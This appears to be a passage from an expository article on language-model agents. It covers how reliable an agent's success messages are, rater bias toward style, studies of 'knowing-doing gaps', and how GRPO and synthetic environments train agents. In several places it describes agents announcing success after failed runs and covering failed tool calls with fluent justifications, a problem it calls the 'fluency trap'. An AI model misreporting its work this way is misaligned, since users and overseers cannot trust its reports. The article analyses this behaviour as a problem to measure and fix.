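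How much should a reader learn from the closing message? That depends on how often the agent writes it after failures, which are then false successes. Suppose an agent completes 80% of refunds and announces success in 95% of the runs where it succeeded. If it also announces success in 60% of the failed runs, the probability that an announced refund exists is

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.95}{0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.60} \approx 0.86,$$

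barely better than the 80% the reader could have assumed without reading anything. If it announces success in only 5% of failed runs, the probability rises to about 99%. The wording could be identical in both cases. These rates are invented, but they show that a message can be good evidence when its writer is reliable, and that its prose doesn't reveal whether that is so.

### What raters reward

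Readers respond to style, as *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) demonstrated. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on conversations with ChatGPT, a cheap method that many people then hoped would reproduce its abilities. About 70 crowd workers compared the results with ChatGPT's answers on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal or better.

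Imitation training didn't improve the model's benchmark results in coding or general knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training did improve the style of the answers. By GPT-4's assessment, the share written in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98% or 99%. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. One imitation model's answer about the difference between two machine-learning algorithms had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

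Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors. GPT-4 showed the same trends as a judge, so the problem wasn't limited to human raters. The study also suggests that imitation can transmit more than style. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same base model on ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling the test, its score rose from 20 to 27. They note that ChatGPT may have seen some test questions in training, which would exaggerate the gap, and that they tried only simple imitation methods.

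More recent evidence comes from arenas, websites where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After accounting for which model wrote each answer and for the other measured features, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text went with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and the same lead in vocabulary variety with 16.8% higher odds. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, this means winning about 53% and 54% of votes, respectively, instead of 50%.

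These effects are small for a single vote but can matter a lot in a ranking, where many models have similar scores. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48. Other arenas already make such adjustments. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Arena.ai's leaderboard has shown style-adjusted ratings by default since May 2025.

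The adjusted ranking doesn't seem to show more accurately which models are better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index, compared with 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The drop from adjusting for formatting is well within the margin of error. Perhaps better models also organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes real information. Votes alone can't settle this, and it would take an experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

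A correlation of 0.717 is respectable, so human preference is of some use as a measure of ability. But it can miss differences in agentic skill, because an arena voter compares two pieces of text. The two refund runs ended with the same message, so a voter would have no basis for choosing between them.

### Too little variation to rank anyone

Fluency used to distinguish models quite well. Mahowald and colleagues compare how systems of different generations continue "The meaning of life is". A simple word-sequence model trained on *Moby Dick* and a neural network from the mid-2010s both produce nonsense. GPT-2's continuation is grammatical but odd, while those from GPT-3 and GPT-4 read like something a person might write. From GPT-3 onward, grammar doesn't help much in telling models apart.

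The accuracy figures from Hanna and colleagues show the same problem. Their five models scored within 7 percentage points of each other on each of the five formal tasks, but scores ranged from 42% to 99% on a functional task, tracking objects in boxes. Another functional task, naming capitals, was too easy to separate the models, and their scores differed by only 4 points.

A measure that hardly varies can't predict much, even if it matters. Suppose fluency and agentic skill have a correlation of $r$ across every language model ever built, and that the spread of fluency among current models is a fraction $u$ of the historical spread. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among current models is

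$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $u = 0.1$, the correlation falls to about 0.13. Measurement error would lower it further. Someone choosing between today's models would learn almost nothing about their skill from their prose, even though fluency and skill were strongly related across the full history of models.

This also means that a weak correlation today doesn't show that fluency and the ability to act are unrelated. The *Moby Dick* model's bad English was a reasonable sign that it couldn't process a refund. Broader measures of general ability still vary a good deal across models, so whether they predict the ability to act better than fluency does is a separate question.

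### Clumsy text, correct action

It is also a mistake to dismiss an agent because it writes badly. Mahowald and colleagues call the equivalent mistake about thought the "bad at thought -> bad at language" fallacy. Suppose the shop's agent makes the right three calls and then writes "lamp cancel ok, 40 back card". The message is badly written, but the agent has still issued the refund.

People with global aphasia show that humans can lose most of their language and still keep other abilities. The imitation study gives a modest example in models, though it concerns knowledge. The original 13-billion-parameter model followed instructions less well and sounded less authoritative than the version trained to imitate, but it answered more factual questions correctly.

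An agent's language can be clumsy only up to a point. A tool call with a missing bracket may not run, so the agent needs correct syntax in the part that the software reads. And if the task includes telling the customer what happened, an agent that writes a message the customer can't understand has failed the task, even if the database is correct.

### The "fluency trap"

*Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by Google engineers on agents that search for and use information, argues that coherent language hides failures in what an agent does. It calls this central worry the "fluency trap". For example, an agent may invent an argument for a function and then give a well-worded justification for a call that can't work. The paper blames training that rewards helpful conversation, which it says leads the agent to respond to a failed call with something plausible instead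 of reporting the error.

As a remedy, they propose verification gates at every step to check whether the plan is possible with the available tools, whether the reasoning is making progress, and, before an action runs, what it would change. In the shop, a dry run could show that the next call would cancel the kettle. They also want agents to abstain more often, and suggest measuring where the first error occurs in a run and how often a system recovers after a gate catches an error.

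The paper reports no experiments, failure rates or other measurements of its own. Its table of 13 failure types comes from earlier work, and its only evidence from practice is "preliminary industrial observations" without numbers. Sinha and colleagues describe as a hypothesis one of their explanations, that training suppresses a model's detection of unsolvable tasks. The paper is better read as a list of things to test than as evidence of how common the trap is.

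Sinha and colleagues' claim that reliability decays exponentially as runs get longer is also too strong as stated. If every step succeeds independently 98% of the time and no error is ever repaired, a 50-step run succeeds with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. But if the agent notices and fixes four out of five errors, the effective success rate per step is 99.6%, and the same run succeeds about 82% of the time. The decay is still exponential, but so much slower that the recovery rate matters more than the fact that the decay is exponential.

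Another proposal, weakest-link reliability, scores a run by the lowest probability at any step. This would catch steps where the model was unsure, but it could miss the fluency trap, since a model can give a very high probability to cancelling item B.

Researchers could test whether fluency masks errors by giving reviewers the same failed runs with either a polished or a plain explanation and counting the errors they miss. To test the claim about training, they could compare one model before and after the training that supposedly causes the problem, on tasks where a tool fails. Until someone reports such results, the probability argument explains how the problem could arise, and the rating studies make it plausible that readers would be misled.

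## Can a model know the right action and still not take it?

In 2024, Paglieri and colleagues published BALROG, a benchmark that uses games to test language models, including models that also handle images. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports that Paglieri and colleagues attributed poor play to a "knowing-doing gap", meaning that the models failed to act on what they knew about a task. Ruoss and colleagues gave the same explanation that year, and in their tests the frontier models of the time barely beat an opponent making random moves at tic-tac-toe.

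Agents that use tools can show something similar. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds agents that answer questions about scientific papers. It describes small models that correctly work out that the answer is probably in a different section, then repeat the search they just did. The paper assumes that this is a knowing-doing gap and doesn't measure it.

With $K$ for identifying the right action and $D$ for taking it, the gap to measure is $P(K) - P(D)$, which is the same as

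$$P(K \text{ and not } D) - P(D \text{ and not } K).$$

A model sometimes takes the right action by luck or habit, which hides some of the failures. With four possible moves, guessing is right a quarter of the time. It is therefore better to look at individual decisions and count how often the model identifies the right action and then does something else. Deciding what counts as identifying the right action is harder. Researchers have used the model's written calculations, its answers to direct questions, and patterns in its activations (the numbers the network computes internally).

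### Buttons with unknown payouts

Schmied and colleagues used a standard problem, the multi-armed bandit. The prompt describes a room with, say, ten coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average, which the model doesn't know. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible, and the prompt lists its recent presses and the rewards they gave. It can keep pressing the best button so far or try others that might be better.

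A well-known algorithm for this, upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. The score is the button's average reward plus a bonus for being little tried. In the simple version that Schmied and colleagues use in their training examples, it is

$$U_a = \bar{r}_a + \sqrt{1/N_a},$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the average reward of button $a$ and $N_a$ is the number of times the player has pressed it. An untried button has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries everything once before it repeats anything. In one of their examples, blue has paid −1.91, green 1.41 and red 0.45 after one press each, while yellow and orange are untried. Green has the best score among the tried buttons, 2.41, but the algorithm presses yellow.

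In the knowing-doing test, Gemma2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, had to write out the algorithm, compute the scores and then act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. Schmied and colleagues counted a calculation as correct ("knowing") if it gave the highest score to the button with the highest true score, so small arithmetic errors didn't matter. They then classified each press ("doing") as optimal if the button had the highest score of all, greedy if it had the highest score only among the buttons already tried, and "other" in all remaining cases.

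The model's calculations were correct 87% of the time. After a correct calculation, it made the greedy press in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%. Schmied and colleagues report these figures inconsistently, giving 89% correct calculations in their appendix and 64% greedy presses in their introduction. In either version, after most correct calculations, the model did not make the press it had calculated to be best.

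Once a player has tried every button, the greedy press is also the optimal one and counts as optimal, so every press in the greedy category happened while at least one button was untried. The model mostly failed to try something new, and a game in which it never pressed orange would add the same mistake to the count at every step. The 58% is therefore less general than it sounds, since it may come from one habit that lasted through many games.

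Other results in the study fit this reading. With ten buttons, Gemma2 27B tried about 65% of them in 50 presses, and it mostly stopped trying new ones after the first ten steps. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button once at the start, it came close to matching UCB, so it could use information about payouts once it had some. The model also explored more when the prompt had numbered options instead of coloured buttons, trying almost 90% of them.

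The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, tended simply to copy actions repeated in its history. When Schmied and colleagues gave it histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times, it chose that action 96% of the time, even though the history contained a better one. The 27-billion-parameter model did this only 14% of the time.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The models wrote out their reasoning, pressed a button and received its payout, with a penalty if they didn't name a valid action. After 30,000 updates, both models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The 2B model at first tried fewer buttons than before training, but ended up trying roughly half of them, about 12 percentage points more than before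 training. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised this share to 70%.

Training also partly weakened the 2B model's copying habit. The share of copied choices fell from 70% to 35% in histories with up to ten repetitions, but stayed high in histories with many repetitions. In tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the same model's average result against a random player rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95, a loss in nearly every game, to 0.

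Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap in the untrained 27B model and the effects of training in the two smaller ones. Better play after training could mean that a model acts on its calculations more often, that its calculations have improved, or that it has picked up a habit of exploring. Telling these apart requires scoring the same model's calculations and button presses before and after training.

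When the 2B model didn't write out its reasoning, reinforcement learning barely brought it up to the level it had reached with reasoning and no training. But when Schmied and colleagues instead trained the model on examples of UCB's play, it did about as well as UCB whether or not the examples included the calculations. So a model can learn to take the right action in this game without writing down why.

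### Looking for knowledge inside the network

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge in the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. The model had to reach a goal on a 9 by 9 grid with walls, collecting a key to open a door on the way. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid with coordinates and said whether the agent had the key, but left out its earlier moves. The model then chose left, right, up or down. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 trajectories, and compared the action the model took after reasoning with the one it gave when forced to answer immediately.

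They had to estimate two things. For the model's belief about its situation, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input and predict the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Combining the predictions gives a probability $q(s)$ for every possible state $s$. For the model's preferences, they fitted a function $g$ that assigns a value to each state, such that the moves the model actually made tend to lead to states with high values. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, the belief-action gap of the chosen action $a_t$ is

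$$R = \max_{a} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a_t))\big].$$

This is the expected value lost by taking $a_t$ instead of the best single action under the decoded belief.

Suppose the probes put a 70% probability on the agent being in cell X and 30% on cell Y, and there are only two possible moves. The numbers are invented:

| Move | Value if in X (70%) | Value if in Y (30%) | Expected value |
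|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.55 |
| Left | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.15 |

The gap is zero if the agent goes up and 1.55 − 1.15 = 0.40 if it goes left. Going left still has a gap of 0.40 when the agent is really in Y, where left was the better move, because the gap is calculated from the agent's belief about its location, not its actual location. An agent that could find out which cell it was in before moving would expect 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.85, which is 0.30 more than one that always goes up. Okcu and colleagues call this 0.30 the value of perfect state information. Adding it to the 0.40 gap gives the total expected loss from going left, 0.70.

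In the experiment, the gap shrank after reasoning, but the probes became less accurate at locating the agent. The position figures below are for states not used to train the probes, and the other figures cover all decisions.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
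| Exact position decoded | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning brought the action closer to what the decoded belief recommends, without improving the model's information about where it was. If so, some failures come from how the model turns information into action rather than from missing information. In the 762 decisions involving states new to the probes, the gap also fell, from 0.316 to 0.199, but total expected loss hardly changed (0.700 to 0.670).

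### Does the model use what a probe finds?

The inference depends on the probes and the value function, and both have problems. The grid is in the prompt, so we should expect the activations to contain some trace of the agent's position. Finding that trace with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it to choose a move. The loss of precision is also hard to interpret because, after reasoning, the probes read only the last three tokens before the answer. Those tokens may mostly carry information about the chosen move, while the model can still use the grid earlier in its context.

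The value function is the weaker of the two. It predicted 29.2% of the model's actions in held-out states before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. When the agent makes a move that $g$ rates poorly, the agent may have failed to follow its preferences, or $g$ may misrepresent those preferences. Because $g$ mispredicts more than half the actions even after reasoning, it must often misrepresent the preferences. Okcu and colleagues also fitted $g$ separately before and after reasoning, so 0.467 and 0.268 were computed with different functions. Part of the drop could occur because the second function fits the model's behaviour better.

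A control experiment offers some support for their view. In a separate grid with four rooms, they trained a function on the same activations to predict the next move on the shortest route instead of the agent's next move. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%, so the activations contained enough information to work out a good move. But a planning program supplied the right answers during training, so the fitted function may be working out the move, rather than the language model.

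Interventions test more directly what the model uses. Okcu and colleagues stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. When the model's probability for its eventual move was still below 0.7, its preference always switched to the suggested move. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases, whereas a neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of all cases. Editing the activations had much less effect. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no better than a random pattern. Replacing the activations of the last 12 or so reasoning tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues note that other edits might work.

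So the written reasoning strongly affected the move, which seems to contradict the bandit experiment, where the model wrote a correct calculation and then ignored it. This may be because the added sentence named a move, while the calculation listed scores from which the model still had to pick the highest. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence that names the highest-scoring button to Gemma's calculations. The two studies also used different models, which may be enough to explain the different results.

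In three decisions in the grid, the agent walked into a wall, but when Okcu and colleagues asked the model whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered yes. These are the closest examples in the grid to a plain knowing-doing failure. They come from a set of decisions picked to study failures, so they don't show how common this is. The questions were also separate from the original run, and may have brought up information that the model hadn't used there.

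The timing of decisions also suggests that factual mistakes explain only part of the problem. The researchers asked six questions about the current state in 682 cases where the preferred move changed during reasoning. At least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, with a median of 524 tokens left.

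### Two parallels outside agent tasks

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a much larger gap in medicine. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model wrote advice, which a program searched for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, the model detected 45.1% of the hazards. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that a randomly chosen hazardous case had a 98.2% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Basu and colleagues subtract the first percentage from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points "between what the model knows and what it does".

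That subtraction mixes two different quantities, since an AUROC isn't a detection rate. Accuracy is a fairer comparison: the probe classified about 96% of all cases correctly and the model's advice about 70%, a gap of 26 points. Even that gap is probably too large, because the phrase search missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better version of the search raised the detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9%.

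Much of what the probe detected may be the wording of the cases. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished the physician's writing from real messages would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe also scored 96% at the earliest layer, where the network has done little processing. But even with the better search, the model failed to recommend urgent action in 39 hazardous cases, more than a quarter.

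Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by changing the model's activations. Their most successful method fixed 19 of the 79 cases the model had missed and broke 4 of the 65 it had got right. As in the grid, being able to read information from a network didn't make it possible to reliably control what it did.

Researchers can also test what a model knows by asking it directly, without a probe. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected science questions with a fatal flaw. In one, a player holds 561 club cards from a deck that started with 543. GPT-4 recognised this as impossible when asked whether the question had a problem, but when simply asked to answer, it calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93.

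| Model | Flaw recognised when asked | Flaw mentioned after a hint | Flaw mentioned when simply answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.1% | 48.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.0% | 40.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.8% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75.2% | 27.8% | 10.2% |

All 1,000 test questions were flawed, so a model that always answered "yes, there is a problem" would score 100% in the first column. Without sound questions for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 95.0% reflects recognition rather than a habit of agreeing. The last column doesn't have this problem, and the flaws that models passed over there are real. The difference between the last two columns also shows that a small change in the instructions can affect whether a model acts on flaws it can recognise.

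### Weighing the explanations

Missing knowledge explains some failures that look like a gap between knowing and acting. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, Schmied and colleagues listed the legal moves in the prompt. Without the list, the trained model's average result dropped from 0.75 to 0.45. Part of the trouble was identifying which squares were free, so a tester who had asked only about strategy might have wrongly concluded that the model knew how to play but failed to act on it. But missing knowledge can't explain the bandit results, at least for the 87% of decisions where the model calculated correctly.

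Poor state tracking is unlikely to explain the failures in either main experiment, because the prompt included the recent presses or the current grid at every step. Still, in a set of 33 grid states chosen for studying failures, gpt-oss-20b correctly answered only 67.4% of questions about whether the key was next to the agent. This rose to 97.0% when Okcu and colleagues took the most common of ten answers, so whether the model "knows" where the key is can depend on how many answers are sampled. State tracking probably matters more for agents on long tasks, where errors accumulate and the relevant fact may be many tool calls back.

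The bandit study is the best evidence for weak execution. The model wrote the calculation and made the choice in the same response, so the knowledge was in its context when it chose. But it failed mostly because it tended not to try new buttons, and the failure was smaller when the options had numbers. This falls well short of showing a general inability to act on knowledge. A shop agent that looks up an order, sees that the lamp has shipped and still tries to cancel it would be making a different kind of mistake, and the bandit figures don't predict how often that would happen.

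Measurement error affects all these studies, especially the clinical one. It probably exaggerates the reported gaps rather than creating them entirely, because some failures remain after every available correction. A cleaner test in the refund shop, which would need no probe or fitted value function, would start from one fixed context, ask the model which call is correct in some runs, and let it act in others. It would include cases where the correct action is to do nothing, and score both kinds of run by the same rule.

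It is uncertain how far these findings apply to today's strongest models. Schmied and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion parameters. They expect their findings to hold for larger models, but call for research on frontier models to check. Okcu and colleagues tested one model with about 20 billion parameters, and Basu and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion. None of the three reports repeating the work on a frontier model. Ruoss and colleagues tested frontier models from 2024, but weak play alone doesn't show whether a model knew the right move and failed to make it. Ahn and colleagues' GPT-4 result comes closest, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and was answering questions, not operating tools.

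## How are language models trained to act?

Developers usually train a model to act by pretraining it on a large body of text, then training it on recorded trajectories, and then letting it attempt tasks while a grader scores the results. In practice, they mix and repeat these stages, but each stage has a different training objective.

### Text about procedures

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of how people do tasks, such as manuals, forum answers and instructions that tell shop staff to look up an order before cancelling it. Pretraining rewards only next-token prediction, but a model can predict the next line of a refund procedure more easily if it has learned the order of the steps, so it picks up some procedural knowledge. That knowledge was enough for ReAct to get working tool calls from a few examples in a prompt.

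But people wrote this text before the model produced anything, so the score can't depend on the effects of anything the model does.

### Imitating recorded runs

Supervised training on trajectories applies the same scoring to more useful text. The model reads the record of a run and learns to predict the tokens the agent produced. If those tokens are $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and $c_j$ is everything in the record before $z_j$, training minimises

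$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_M(z_j \mid c_j).$$

Tool results belong to $c_j$, but developers normally leave them out of the sum because the agent didn't choose them.

Training a model to imitate a recorded agent teaches it the format of a tool call and habits such as reading before writing. It also teaches details that don't matter. If the recorded agent looked up a customer's order before the cancellation policy, a model that prefers to check the policy first gets a worse score, even though the refund would be the same.

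Human recordings are expensive, so researchers now generate most of these trajectories. *WRIT* (Gu, Han and Zhou, 2026) starts from the correct action. Its software picks valid records from an airline database, constructs the booking the agent should make, and executes it in a sandbox to get the correct final database. A request then describes the booking without giving the flight number. In one example, the customer wants the 8:00 flight from Newark to Houston on 25 May, which the agent can find with two lookups. In a harder version, the customer wants the fastest flight on either of two days from either of two airports. The correct booking is the same, but the agent needs nine lookups.

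A second model plays the customer, following a script that may tell it to give the wrong date at first or claim that another agent has already approved the request. Gu and colleagues keep only the successful runs for the model being trained to imitate, but within each run the score still measures how closely its output matches the record.

Trained on 2,000 such trajectories, a 4-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.1 (with GPT-5.1's reasoning switched off) on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Airline service is also one of the benchmark's domains, so familiarity with the domain may explain part of the result.

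Cho, Jeong and Park (2026), in *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale*, got less even results from training on generated conversations. Their 30-billion-parameter model rose from 22.8 to 42.1 on the benchmark's telecom tasks and from 54.4 to 57.8 on retail, but stayed at 56.0 on airline. The larger model they used to generate responses, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 56.4 on airline, which may be why training on its responses didn't help with those tasks. But it scored 75.3 on retail, so the same explanation can't account for the small gain there.

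### Rewarding what happened

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself in a working environment. After each attempt, a grader checks the result and assigns a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the tokens from high-reward attempts.

This is the only one of these stages in which the reward depends on the results of the model's own actions. If the model cancels the kettle, the database shows the wrong item cancelled and the reward is 0, however common that call was in earlier training data. If it checks the policy before looking up the order but still issues the right refund, it gets the full reward. The model also ends up in situations caused by its own mistakes, which may never appear in recordings of a more careful agent.

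van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as something that uses feedback on its actions to adapt its policy. Reinforcement learning builds that adaptation into the model's weights. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, and the agent can respond to feedback only through the text in its context.

### Eight attempts at one refund

A widely used algorithm for this training is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came out of work on mathematical reasoning in 2024. A reward of 1 isn't very informative by itself, since the task may have been easy. Older methods often trained a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the average reward as that estimate.

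Suppose the model attempts the lamp refund eight times, each time with a fresh copy of the database, and succeeds twice. The rewards $r_i$ are two ones and six zeros. Their mean is $\bar{r} = 2/8 = 0.25$, and their standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-0.25)^2 + 6(0-0.25)^2}{8}} = 0.433.$$

Each run gets an advantage, which is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}.$$

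A success gets $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ and a failure gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The total for the two successes is equal in size and opposite in sign to the total for the six failures.

The algorithm then adjusts the weights. For token $t$ of run $i$, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the run took place. A common version of GRPO maximises the average over all the model's tokens of

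$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

Training pushes a token's probability up when its advantage is positive and down when it is negative. The clip limits how far one batch of runs can move the model. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if the model had given item A a probability of 0.50 in a successful run, raising it above 0.60 would not increase the training objective any further for that run. Some versions also penalise drifting too far from the original model.

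The size of the push depends on how many attempts succeed:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean. The formula becomes 0/0, which the software treats as zero, so the rewards don't change the weights. The group still takes as much computation as one with mixed results.

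With a success rate of $p$ per attempt, the probability of such a group is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. The probability is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time, but 85% for one it solves 2% of the time. Developers therefore need tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model they are training.

### One reward for a whole run

GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage. If a failed run looked up the right order, read the right policy and then wrongly cancelled the kettle, GRPO makes all three calls less likely, including the two correct ones. It also makes unnecessary calls more likely when they occur in a successful run, such as repeating the same lookup three times.

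Comparing many runs partly corrects this. Suppose both successful runs looked up the order, as did three of the six failures. The average advantage of the runs with a lookup is $(2 \times 1.73 - 3 \times 0.58)/5 \approx +0.35$, while the three without one average −0.58, so training favours looking up the order. But if all eight runs had looked it up, their advantages would cancel out, and this group would provide no evidence about whether the lookup helped. In longer runs, more steps share a single number, so it takes more runs to separate useful steps from harmless ones.

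Developers can reward intermediate steps, but they have to decide in advance which steps deserve it. For example, a bonus for reading the policy would also go to an agent that reads it and then ignores it.

### Manufactured shops

Reinforcement learning needs environments that can run thousands of times, reset after each attempt and check the result automatically. A real shop, for example, can't do this with real orders, so researchers generate artificial environments.

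*Agent World Model* (2026) starts with a scenario and a list of tasks. The pipeline designs a small database for them, fills it with invented records, generates Python tools that read and change the records, and exposes the tools through MCP. It then generates checks that determine the reward for each task. *AutoForge* (2025) starts from existing tool documentation. A language model identifies the attributes the database needs, such as a project number, but the pipeline fills in their values only when it creates the tasks, so that the database matches the tasks.

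Some pipelines have no working tools. In the first version of Cho and colleagues' pipeline, a language model simulated the tools by making up the result of each call. It could report that the lamp order had been cancelled and then list the order as active five messages later, and a reward based on that conversation would depend on what the simulator wrote. Their later version runs real database queries, but it produced only about 19,000 of the roughly 362,000 samples they generated. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, combined the two approaches for its Kimi K2 model. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of outside notes, a simulator provided speed and scale, while real sandboxes executed code and verified results.

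Training tasks should also give the model a reason to use tools, because a model that can answer a question from memory can earn the full reward without them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes tasks designed to be impossible, or at least much slower, without particular tools.

The scale of this training has grown quickly. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's report on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, with runs of up to a million tokens and sandboxes that keep their state. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, there were 51 million sandboxes, each a small virtual machine. They ran on kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*, which handles up to 1.5 million different disk images, the files these machines start from.

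K3's training also shows that reinforcement learning isn't always the last stage. Separate research notes, also titled *Kimi K3*, describe supervised training followed by reinforcement learning of nine expert models for different domains and levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot finally trained a single model to imitate all nine experts on text that the single model had generated. K3's final scores don't show how much each stage contributed.

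### An experiment with business tasks

A smaller experiment gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox, a sandbox where an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and changes records in a business database. Each task has several checks scored 0 or 1, and the reward is the product of the scores, so an agent that issues the right refund but also opens a duplicate support ticket gets 0.

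They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on 187 tasks with GRPO. To choose the tasks, they estimated the model's success rate on each candidate from several attempts before training. They dropped tasks with an estimated rate below 8% or at least 90%, and used GPT-5.4 to probe whether tasks were solvable. They scheduled 18 groups of eight attempts for each training round, and the software replaced groups in which all eight got the same reward.

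Both versions then attempted 507 test tasks 20 times each. The figures are percentages of successful attempts:

| Domain | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.03 | 67.91 | 3.88 |
| Auto insurance | 47.85 | 56.45 | 8.60 |
| Hotel booking | 53.41 | 62.69 | 9.28 |
| Bank IT support | 47.88 | 62.40 | 14.52 |
| Consulting IT and HR | 45.69 | 54.51 | 8.82 |
| All tasks | 51.70 | 60.78 | 9.08 |

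The standard errors of the two overall scores are 1.56 and 1.68 points, so the overall gain is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of test tasks. The retail gain and the trained model's lead over GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's much more expensive flagship, which scored 58.31%, could both easily be noise.

Li and colleagues say the training and test tasks are disjoint, which rules out simply memorising the answers to test tasks. In describing the training, they don't say whether the two sets share companies, policies or databases. If they do, the model may have learned the cancellation rules of one fictional hotel chain, and its test results would be weaker evidence of skill elsewhere. Training on four of the domains and testing on the fifth would help to show whether the model learned general skills or the rules of particular companies.

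The paper also doesn't explain how the "best checkpoint", the saved version of the model whose results it reports, was chosen. If the choice was based on scores on the test tasks, the 60.78% result is somewhat too high. But training and testing used different models to simulate the customer, so the agent can't have gained just by adapting to one simulator's habits.

### New abilities or more dependable ones?

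Those 9 points could come from tasks the model couldn't do before, or from tasks it could already do some of the time. Researchers disagree about which kind of task accounts for most of the gains from reinforcement learning, and most of the debate has been about maths problems.

The way GRPO works favours the second answer. A task produces no learning signal until at least one attempt succeeds, so the algorithm mostly strengthens behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. Li and colleagues reinforced this tendency by removing tasks that the untrained model almost never solved.

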